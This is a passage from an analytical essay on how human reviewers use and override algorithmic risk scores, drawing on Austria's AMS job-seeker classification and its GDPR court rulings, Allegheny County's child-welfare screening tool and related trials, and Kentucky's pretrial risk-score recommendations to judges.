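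The two kinds of error harm different parties. If the model wrongly predicts that someone will find work, she may lose support she needs, whereas the opposite error may lead the AMS to pay for a course she could have done without. An agency that mainly wants to save money will worry more about unnecessary courses, and an adviser sitting opposite the client may worry more about her losing support. Achterhold and colleagues found that most standard techniques for reducing bias narrowed the gap between women and men with only a modest loss of performance, so the leadership could have reduced some of this bias before any adviser saw a score.

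The 30 per cent figure doesn't apply to Austria as a whole. The published regression was a simplified version of the procedure the AMS used, and the sample contained only young people in one city. The AMS had also promised full support to everyone under 25 regardless of group, so a wrong classification would have mattered less for some young clients. Still, among people like those in the sample, an adviser who accepted every result would have been wrong in about three cases out of ten. An adviser who could tell which results were wrong could have done a lot of good by overriding them.

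### Article 22 and the first two decisions

The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person still has at least the right to demand human intervention, to express their own view and to contest the decision.

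Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the adviser legally counts as the decision-maker, the article and the rights it grants do not apply. A client whose adviser copies the software's result could then have fewer rights than one whom the software classified without an adviser.

On 16 August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited AMAS from the start of 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It gave two reasons. The first was that the statute governing the AMS described its tasks only in general terms and did not authorise profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The second was Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but argued that they did not bind the AMS and that nobody could review compliance with them. It could not rule out that some decisions would rest on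 the score alone, and noted that advisers might adopt results routinely because consultations were short.

That worry about tired staff is plausible, but it sets a demanding standard, because hardly any system with human review could rule out that a reviewer will sometimes just agree with the algorithm.

The Federal Administrative Court heard the AMS's appeal and lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. It found a sufficient legal basis in the AMS statute and read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. It accepted that advisers would decide, citing the guidelines, which it considered binding on the whole AMS, along with the working instructions, the training and the compulsory interview. It treated the point about short consultations as a separate matter because, in its view, the case was not about whether the AMS prevented its staff from misusing a lawful system.

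The authority inferred from the advisers' working conditions that they might not make the decisions themselves, and the court inferred from their instructions that they would, but neither relied on decisions advisers had actually made.

### When a score is already the decision

The authority appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the EU Court of Justice to rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes it to banks, which decide whether to lend. On the face of it, the only decision is the one made by people at the bank.

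The EU court disagreed on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated and had a significant effect, because a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in nearly all cases. The court therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. The German version of the judgment uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" and sounds like a higher bar than "strongly".

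The court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not require SCHUFA to explain the score, and banks generally don't know how the score is produced. This argument fits the AMS less well, since the same organisation ran the software and employed the advisers, so a job-seeker would have known whom to ask.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof still applied the test to AMAS in its ruling of 21 December 2023 (Ro 2021/04/0010). According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco's *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, the court first accepted that the AMS had a general legal basis for processing the data. That resolved much of the authority's first argument, but the court still had to decide on Article 22.

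The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the advisers' final say did not settle whether AMAS was decisive, because the bank in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. The separation between the calculation and the final decision might be purely formal. The advisers' training and instructions could justify the assumption that they would not rely exclusively on AMAS, but did not rule out that it was decisive. The lower court would have to establish which other factors advisers considered, how much weight these carried and how the AMS intended the result to be used.

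The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that whether AMAS was an automated decision depended on whether the score was decisive for the grouping, and it sent the case back because nobody had established this. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco summarise the ruling almost as if it had found AMAS to be an automated decision because the score could influence the grouping. The court added that if Article 22 did apply, the AMS statute had no provision permitting the system, but it left open whether there was a sufficient legal basis elsewhere.

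### The ruling of 2025 and the end of the project

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again and gave more detail on how the system worked. PPC Land quotes the court's conclusion that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Advisers were authorised, and even obliged, to depart from the calculated value where their own assessment differed, and they always held a personal interview before making that assessment.

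The court also relied on several features that made it easier to disagree with the software. Once an adviser had corrected a value, AMAS could not overwrite it. Advisers could read a detailed explanation of each classification, and every regional office had a person who checked results that an adviser found implausible. An ombudsman in each office handled clients' complaints. The AMS tracked corrections so it could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the software's results. Slides in NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) list many of the same safeguards, including the monitoring, under the ruling's case number.

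The authority had submitted expert reports suggesting that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. According to PPC Land, the court found no indications that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The court thus looked for evidence that advisers would just follow the score, whereas in 2020 the authority had asked whether it could rule this out.

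Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. It also describes the ruling as supporting the continued use of AMAS, but the system no longer existed. In The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, says that the ban had covered storing the data as well as using it, so in autumn 2020 the AMS had to delete everything it had developed, at a loss of about €2.5 million. Kopf does not plan to revive the project, and says that one would probably use AI today instead of the regressions.

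### What would show that an adviser decides

Because AMAS never ran nationwide, the courts had to predict how advisers would behave. Advisers' formal authority is poor evidence, since the bank in the SCHUFA case had complete authority over its loans and still refused nearly everyone with a poor score. The interview is better evidence, because without it an adviser would have little information that the software lacks and hardly any grounds to correct it. But he can also hold a friendly half-hour conversation and then confirm the group already on his screen. Training can teach him that the software doesn't account for debts or motivation, but it doesn't give him more time, and he must still explain any disagreement.

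The safeguards that impressed the court in 2025 are more persuasive, because some make it easier to override the algorithm and others might expose an adviser who never does. But if the AMS had started to question advisers who made few corrections, some would probably have made a few for show.

Polish caseworkers could change the classifications suggested by a profiling system for the unemployed, but a study by Niklas and colleagues (2015) found that they hardly ever did. Allhutter and colleagues, who cite the study, give no percentage. Caseworkers also became more suspicious of job-seekers who asked how the system had reached its result. The Polish case is a warning that advisers may rarely use their power to overrule a system, but it doesn't show that the Austrian safeguards would have failed, since Polish offices may not have had anything like them.

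A low rate of changes does not prove that the score determines advisers' decisions, either, because they might have chosen the same group without it. An agency could test this by hiding the score from advisers in a random half of cases until they had recorded their own assessment. If advisers chose the score's group in 95 out of 100 cases when they saw the score, and in 70 when they didn't, the score would be changing about 25 decisions in every 100. That number would come much closer to answering the question the Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked than any guideline or training plan could. To find out whether the 25 changes were improvements, the agency would have to follow what happened to the clients.

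The AMS could have run such a test during its pilot. It would at least have had a record of how often advisers corrected a value, but if Kopf's account of the deletion is complete, that record has probably been deleted too. Achterhold and colleagues mention a study by Linecker (2022), who interviewed caseworkers about the trial. Interviews can reveal why advisers disagreed with the software, though people are not very reliable at judging how much a number influenced them.

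Even a successful test would cover only the choice of group. An adviser could move a client from C to B, but the leadership had decided the thresholds and what each group would receive. The leadership never explained its reasons very clearly. Synthesis first said it had set the thresholds using a statistical rule that balanced the two kinds of error, while the AMS later said it had chosen them so that errors would collect in group B, where fewer people would lose support as a result. Synthesis left the choice of 7 and 24 months to the AMS and did not explain it, which Austria's Ombudsman Board criticised. The Board also observed that if the predictions of low prospects had been right, the AMS's support had evidently not improved those people's chances.

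The Board could criticise the AMS, but the AMS faced a binding order only in the legal proceedings. Those concerned data protection, so nobody there had to decide whether it was right to give less help to the people with the worst prospects. The Austrian Academy of Sciences, summarising a longer study of AMAS by its Institute of Technology Assessment, recommends rights of access and objection for job-seekers and public consultations wherever public bodies use such systems. An objection could correct one woman's classification, but only something like a public consultation would have made the AMS's leadership defend the groups themselves.

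## Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

The system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, went into full use, unlike the Austrian one. Staff on the child-protection hotline have worked with its scores since August 2016, and researchers have examined thousands of their decisions.

When a teacher or relative reports a concern about a child, a call screener looks up the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The screener then recommends either investigating the family ("screening in") or closing the report ("screening out"), and a supervisor decides. The screener and supervisor are both reviewers, while the leadership of the county's Department of Human Services is the strategic decision-maker. The county must investigate some calls regardless of the tool's score, including those about bodily injury or sexual abuse. The tool can affect the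 decision only for other calls, where Pennsylvania law lets the county choose whether to investigate.

### What the score predicts and what the caller adds

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates how likely a judge is to order the child removed from home within two years of the report. The screener sees a number from 1 to 20, calculated from hundreds of items in administrative records, such as criminal history and earlier reports about the family.

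*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The screen displayed the higher of the two predictions for the child most at risk. If the prediction of removal reached 18 for any child, it also showed the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, staff could still close the report if a supervisor approved.

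For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the county's office observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They saw only 21 recommendations or decisions involving the tool, so their study is better evidence of why staff disagreed with it than of how often they did.

Callers often told screeners things that were missing from the records. In one case a father's history seemed to have raised the score, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff closed the report. In another the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child, and staff chose to investigate. Screeners also saw parents in custody disputes report each other repeatedly. Each report can raise the score, even if it is false.

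Since 2018 the tool has used the current allegation, but only as a broad category such as "neglect" or "caregiver substance abuse". A screener can't enter, for example, that the caller is an angry former husband.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

After the launch, a fault in the database queries turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros. The tool could therefore score a family with a long history of contact with child welfare as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most of the scores shown to screeners were close to correct, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the "mandatory" label.

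The researchers studied decisions from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded reports in which staff had no choice or saw no score, which left 11,802 reports. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and only about 30 per cent of the others. If staff had simply followed the score, they would have investigated both groups at about the same rate. Of the families investigated, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

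Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all families with the "mandatory" label and 57 per cent of those who had it by mistake, so supervisors were only somewhat more willing to waive a mistaken label. Below the top range of scores, an overestimate made no clear difference to what staff did.

After the launch, the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45 per cent, but among families whose correct score called for the label, it rose from 58 to 71 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this rise to the tool. Yet staff investigated these families at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The tool's arrival may have led screeners to read the records more closely, but the data can't show whether it did.

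The study has other limits. The fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that screeners could hear on the phone. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have produced, but the correct output could itself have been a poor guide to the child's safety. County staff decided whether a family received services, and the researchers could observe those decisions only for families under investigation.

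Part of what helped the screeners was that they could open the same records that the tool had misread and see the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also mattered that these screeners had learned to decide without a score. That advantage may not last, since four of the nine call screeners in the study by Kawakami and colleagues had never done the job without the tool.

### Racial gaps with and without the staff

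Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions of county staff with those the tool would have made alone. In April 2022, just before they were due to present the work, the county told them that they had used the wrong dataset and an unreliable way of identifying children. They repeated the analysis with the data the county recommended, which reduced the number of children from 51,750 to 35,697. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the corrected figures in the first three rows below. The last row follows from its counts of children with the "mandatory" label.

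| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, investigating every child it rates high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The gap in the staff's own decisions hardly changed when the tool arrived. It was smaller only in comparison with the gap that would have existed if the county had let the software decide. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) reached the same two conclusions in a working paper.

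The comparison is also a little unfair to the tool. Investigating every high-risk child would have meant investigating about 59 per cent of these Black and white children, whereas staff investigated about 47 per cent, and more investigations leave room for a bigger gap. But the last row suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because there the tool selects far fewer children than staff did and the gap is still larger than theirs.

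The correction reversed one result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the staff (51.0 against 46.5 per cent), but with the new data it was less accurate (48.4 against 50.4 per cent). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is better. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, so the decision whether to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it. The staff were also not trying to predict removal.

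A smaller racial gap also does not prove that the staff decided well. They could have narrowed it by noticing facts the tool lacked, or by giving less weight to things the county wanted them to consider. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the research team's own summary, quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker may have known that this parent had changed, or may have thought that nobody should count such an old sentence.

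### Disagreements about facts and about aims

The disagreement about the jailed father's case was over facts. If the department's leaders had known that he never saw the child, they would probably have closed the report too.

Truancy cases are different because more information about the family would not settle whether to investigate. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that a high score is plainly wrong when the only complaint about a 15- or 16-year-old is that the child skips school, because this doesn't put the child in much danger. But the tool estimates the chance of foster care placement within two years, not present danger. That chance may well be high for a teenager with a long history in the county's records, in which case the score is right and the supervisor is also right that the child is safe today. Whether to investigate then depends on whether investigations are meant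 to address present danger or the risk of later placement.

Many staff saw their job as making sure that children were safe in the near term. Some rejected deciding by longer-term risk, while others thought it a useful addition to their own view but didn't know how to combine the two. In a 2018 interview that Kawakami and colleagues cite, a deputy director of the department said that screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation" and that getting them to trust the score was a process. The deputy director was treating a difference in aims as a lack of trust, since a screener can fully believe a prediction of long-term risk and still think that the decision should depend on the child's immediate safety.

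Staff often couldn't tell which kind of disagreement they had, because they knew so little about the tool. Its designers and administrators had withheld details, fearing that screeners would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the screeners experimented, betting on scores before running the tool and running it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were right, but some screeners believed that the more people a report named, the higher the score would be, when in fact additional children lower it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 although nothing in the inputs seemed to have changed.

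### Who had to explain a disagreement

A supervisor had to write down the reasons for closing a report with a score of 18 or more. The designers wanted this step to make staff think, but staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some had stopped giving feedback after receiving replies that only explained why the score was right.

The department's analytics team also held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the "mandatory" label. Nobody had told the staff how many overrides were too many, but several believed they had exceeded the limit in some months. Some admitted they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgement. One supervisor wanted to avoid being "accused of not using the tool".

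Austria's employment service had planned to watch for advisers who accepted the algorithm's recommendations too readily, but Allegheny County watched for staff who overrode them too readily. This is defensible because a child may come to serious harm after a supervisor closes a high-scoring report, and the supervisor's written reasons would help an inquiry understand the decision. But a supervisor who opened an investigation only because of the score did not have to justify it in the same way, even though an investigation could frighten the family and waste a caseworker's time.

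Caseworkers complained. They investigate families but don't see the scores, so supervisors found it hard to explain why they had sent a caseworker to a family nobody was really worried about. One screener estimated that the county would need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of these studies can show whether children were better off. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) comes closer, with a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The tool there was similar and gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, but it did not use the current allegation.

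Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see the score for a random half of families, after hearing an account of the call. They could ignore it, and no score made an investigation mandatory. Their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the county's decisions could not directly affect. Where teams had access to the score, children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher on this index than those who did not.

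These results are encouraging but not very secure. The fall in injuries misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the fall in the index only just meets it. The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance but not the index that combines them. An earlier version of Grimon and Mills's paper reported a 29 per cent fall in injuries. Grimon and Mills thank Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Colorado tool and helped to create Allegheny's. They describe the trial as part of a research programme that she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also helped to develop Allegheny's tool.

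The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They were not following the score, since they investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without it and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it. With the score available, caseworkers found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they investigated, compared with 6 per cent without it. The children whose reports the teams closed also had fewer worrying hospital visits later.

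Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody in their notes and used words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. However, the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

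Requiring an investigation for the highest scores would probably have added little once teams could see the score. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could. This is evidence against a rule like Allegheny's, though the trial did not test such a rule directly.

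In another randomised evaluation, reviewers did act on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors in Northampton County a score for some of 4,752 referrals. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The score seems to have worked more as its designers would expect, so professionals can benefit from one in ways other than the pattern seen in Colorado.

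### Did screeners correct the tool or replace the county's policy?

Allegheny's screeners may have corrected a useful but fallible tool. Another interpretation is that the county had decided to give more weight to long-term risk, and its screeners kept following their own policy of responding to immediate danger.

The county's policy was unclear. Public descriptions presented the tool as additional information that did not replace professional judgement. But staff understood from the "mandatory" label and the monthly meetings about overrides that the leadership expected them to agree with high scores. A supervisor who closed a high-scoring report could claim to be following the publicly described policy, while the analytics team suspected a breach of the leadership's expectations.

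The faulty scores are the best evidence that screeners correct the tool's errors. Staff investigated families whose risk the tool had underestimated much more often than others with the same displayed score, and a preference for immediate safety alone would not obviously produce that pattern. The racial figures are consistent with either explanation, and the interviews contain examples of both. The Colorado trial shows that professionals who depart from a score can still serve an aim they share with their leadership, protecting children from harm. But those social workers decided in teams and had no override rate to worry about. Some research on judges shows that their overrides made decisions worse.

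Allegheny's screeners most likely did both. The county could find out more by asking supervisors to record whether each override rests on a fact missing from the records or on a different view of what should count. It could then follow the hospital records of children whose reports staff had closed despite high scores. If those children did no worse than average, the leadership would have reason to change its policy instead of pressing staff to comply.

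### The replies to critics and the tool today

The county and the developers have answered criticism mainly by pointing to evaluations. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill analysed the tool's ethics before its launch and that an independent evaluation followed. In *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the county's Department of Human Services reviews research on this and similar tools and contrasts their perceived effects with their actual ones.

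Critics object that a model that predicts removals is trained on the system's own past decisions. Grimon and Mills say removal was chosen as the outcome in Colorado because, though it involves some discretion, it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records.

The county's correction of Cheng and colleagues' data removed an apparent rise of about ten percentage points in the investigation rate after the tool's launch, but it also removed the tool's apparent lead in accuracy. The large racial gap under the tool alone remained.

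The faulty scores and the racial comparison both date from before the end of 2018, when the county stopped using public welfare records in the calculation. The tool also began to include the type of allegation in 2018, and the department's 2024 description mentions only the prediction of removal. The current version might produce a larger or smaller gap. The department's website still describes the tool as assisting call screeners.

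The Associated Press reported in *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* that the US Justice Department was examining the Allegheny tool after concerns that it could discriminate against families with disabilities. According to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), the inquiry had been open since 2022 and had produced no public findings as of July 2026. The source is an advocacy newsletter hostile to such tools, so its claim that the inquiry remains open needs confirmation.

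The federal Administration for Children and Families has encouraged the use of predictive tools. FREOPP, a think tank, cites a 2026 issue brief in which the agency discusses how predictive risk modelling could improve children's safety. PMC Intelligence Desk describes a federal offer of up to ten grants, each of $400,000 to $600,000, for child-welfare agencies to pilot predictive analytics, including tools that help staff make decisions during hotline calls.

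## Judges and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial on a promise to return, require money first (money bail), or keep him in jail. In many courts, the judge receives a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Researchers call either event pretrial misconduct.

A legislature that introduces such a score has less control over judges than Allegheny County had over its screeners. It can require judges to look at the score and to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation. But judges are independent, so it can't call one in to ask why so many high-risk defendants were released last month. Many judges can still lose their jobs, because they have to win elections and voters hear about it when a released defendant commits a serious crime.

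### What the tools recommend and why legislatures wanted them

The tools range from simple checklists to software that outsiders can't inspect. More than 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). The assessment's designers derived the points from 750,000 observations. COMPAS, another tool, has hundreds of inputs, and how it combines them is not public.

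Legislatures turned to risk scores partly because the jails were full of people awaiting trial. According to figures Albright cites, these people make up two-thirds of US jail inmates and 95 per cent of the growth in the jail population over 20 years. Albright also cites an estimate by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) that jails could hold 42 per cent fewer people, with no increase in crime, if an algorithm made the bail decisions. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) also mentions the hope that scores would make judges' decisions more uniform.

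Kentucky's legislature decided which risk scores lead to a recommendation of release. The state has used risk scores since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The version introduced in March 2011 scored defendants from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. House Bill 463, which took effect that June, recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk.

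This recommendation covered 90 per cent of cases, although judges had been granting such terms in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that to match the existing rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. The predictions would have been the same with either cut-off, so when the legislature chose 14, it was deciding how many people should have to pay for their release.

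Judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk". A court officer telephoned the judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and reported the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

### A mistake that costs more against the recommendation

Like the hypothetical employment adviser, a judge may lose more from a mistake made by departing from the recommendation than from one made by following it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, build on their earlier model, which treats this as a principal-agent problem. The principal designs the algorithm, and the judge is the agent. The principal and the judge agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the judge has private information about the defendant.

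Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will commit misconduct if released, after she has taken everything into account, including the recommendation. If she detains someone who would have behaved, the loss is c_I. If she releases someone who then commits misconduct, it is c_II. Her average loss is therefore *p* × c_II when she releases and (1 − *p*) × c_I when she detains, and she does best to release whenever

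*p* ≤ c_I/(c_I + c_II).

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention. If she releases the defendant anyway and he commits misconduct, she suffers an additional loss, Δ_II, because she ignored a warning. The principal doesn't share this loss. She now releases only when

*p* ≤ c_I/(c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

If all three losses equal 1, the threshold for detention falls from one half to one third. Suppose a defendant has an estimated risk of 40 per cent. By the shared standard, the expected loss is 0.4 from releasing him and 0.6 from detaining him, so the judge should release him. But the recommendation doubles her own loss if a release goes wrong, from 1 to 2. Her expected loss from releasing him is then 0.8, so she detains him. The principal's recommendation has led her to a decision that the principal itself would reject.

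As the extra loss grows, the judge follows the recommendation more often and her decisions become worse for the principal. Having no recommendation can be better than having any if the judge knows far more than the algorithm but is too afraid of blame to use her knowledge. The harm occurs mainly in doubtful cases, because a judge who is certain that a defendant will behave risks nothing by releasing him.

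Paperwork works differently, because the judge has to do it even when her override turns out to be right. If she loses a fixed amount *d* from each override and 1 from either kind of mistake, she overrides a recommendation to detain only if *p* is at most (1 − *d*)/2. When *d* is 0.4, that threshold is 30 per cent. When *d* is greater than 1, she detains even a defendant who is certain to behave. An employer or agency that deliberately imposes such a burden can therefore prevent even overrides that everyone would welcome.

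Judges probably risk much more by releasing someone against advice than by detaining them against it. People notice when a released defendant commits a crime, but they can't see how a detained one would have behaved. Elections make this difference more visible. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges, found that those up for re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain. It also reports that their decisions soon returned to normal and that misconduct hardly changed. The software and the law presumably stayed the same over those weeks, so the most likely explanation is that the judges feared voters.

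This assumes that the judge and the principal agree about how serious each of the two basic mistakes is. If a judge is much harsher than the legislature, making it harder for her to reject a recommendation to release can move her decisions closer to the legislature's policy. The legislature will welcome that, but her decisions will also make less use of what she knows about individual defendants.

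### When the algorithm should stay silent

The model's remedy is to let the algorithm make no recommendation in some cases. It would recommend release or detention only when doing so was very likely to improve on the decision the judge would make alone.

Suppose a judge has 100 clear cases and 100 doubtful ones. She would decide 80 of the clear cases and 70 of the doubtful ones correctly on her own, while the algorithm would get 90 and 55 right. If fear of blame makes her follow every recommendation, she makes 145 correct decisions, five fewer than she would alone. If the algorithm makes recommendations only in the clear cases and she decides the doubtful ones herself, she makes 160.

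McLaughlin and Spiess proved in earlier work that, with this third option, some rule always does at least as well as either the judge or the algorithm alone. The proof assumes that judges face no added penalty for errors when the algorithm makes no recommendation. If judges come to read a missing recommendation as a warning, some of the old fear will return. The designer also has to find out where judges do better unaided, which is difficult because nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

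The same logic applies when the judge sees a percentage, because a high number can act as a recommendation even if nobody calls it one. Withholding scores near the middle can then improve decisions, even though it gives the judge less information. A judge without the extra fear would always do better with the full score.

McLaughlin and Spiess have since tested different recommendation rules in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best rule was based on the assumption that people would take advice only where they were unsure. Participants who received its recommendations did better than unaided participants and any of the algorithms alone. This result is encouraging for selective advice, but the participants did not have to worry about voters or about what a released defendant might do.

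A designer could also skew the recommendation instead of withholding it. In *Decision-aid or Controller?* the algorithm picks the recommendation that will bring the judge's final decision closest to the ideal one. Suppose the ideal severity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's own view is 0.8, and she always settles halfway between that view and the recommendation. Recommending the ideal 0.5 leads to a decision of 0.65, while recommending 0.2 leads to 0.5. Skewing gives the designer more control than withholding, but it works by misleading the judge about the defendant, whereas withholding deceives nobody. A court seems unlikely to accept such deception from a legislature.

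### Whether Kentucky's recommendation gave judges cover

Kentucky's law recommended leniency, so it could have reduced judges' fear of blame. In Albright's model, a judge takes the blame if she releases someone who then commits misconduct, but if she was following a recommendation, the legislature that issued it takes some of that blame. If she initially weighs a mistaken release and a mistaken detention equally, halving the blame for a mistaken release raises the highest probability of misconduct at which she will release someone from one half to two thirds.

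An extra loss of 1 for being harsh when the recommendation is to release would raise the threshold by the same amount, so bail decisions alone can't show which explanation is right. Albright's is more plausible because hardly anyone finds out when a judge was needlessly harsh.

Kentucky is a good place to test whether recommendations affect judges beyond telling them how risky a defendant is, because judges there already had access to the risk levels before the law. Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

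Albright also compared defendants just below the cut-off of 14 points with those just above it. Judges had treated the two groups differently even before the law, since one was labelled "moderate" and the other "high", and more of the people above the line had felony convictions. The gap in the share of defendants who avoided money bail was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 afterwards, so the recommendation accounts for the other 6.2. Among defendants with a score of 14, 16 per cent avoided money bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

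Some of that increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that they already did so in about 80 per cent of cases. If the label caused the whole original gap, considering it in every case would have widened the gap from 6.5 to about 8.1 points. The requirement would then account for 1.6 of the 6.2 points, and the recommendation would have raised lenient decisions by a little under 30 per cent. Albright's own range is 30 to 40 per cent, whereas an earlier draft (2024) gave 50 per cent.

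A further check covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could learn hardly anything new about them from the risk level, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points.

The evidence has weaknesses. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the comparison group of high-risk defendants was small. The bill was about 150 pages long and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded the cases affected by that change, but other parts of the law could also have influenced judges.

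The recommendation very probably changed decisions, but it is less clear that it did so by giving judges cover from blame. They may instead have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree with the recommendation. In a summary for the Minneapolis Fed, Albright uses the broader phrase "changing the cost of certain decisions". The direct evidence for cover is anecdotal. In New York, for example, judges have told courtrooms that they released people only because the law forced them to. A better test would be whether the recommendation had a bigger effect on judges who were about to face voters.

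The assessments changed bail decisions much more than they changed the number of people in jail. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without money bail rose 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory, but defendants who could have paid bail would have been released anyway. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million Kentucky cases, found only a small increase in the number of people released. The change in bail decisions faded as judges returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased. The American Constitution Society brief likewise concludes that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. It also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

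The legislature thus changed what judges did on the telephone for a while, but did not get the smaller jail population it wanted. Some of the judges' resistance may have been sensible, given the rise in misconduct among released defendants. But if the legislature expected more releases to lead to some additional missed court dates, it could reply that it had already accepted them.

### How good the overrides are

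Judges don't always catch a tool's mistakes. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of sentencing guidelines, an older kind of recommendation that officials calculated from the features of a case. When someone miscalculated the recommended sentence, the error affected the sentence the judge imposed. Allegheny's screeners did better when scores were too low.

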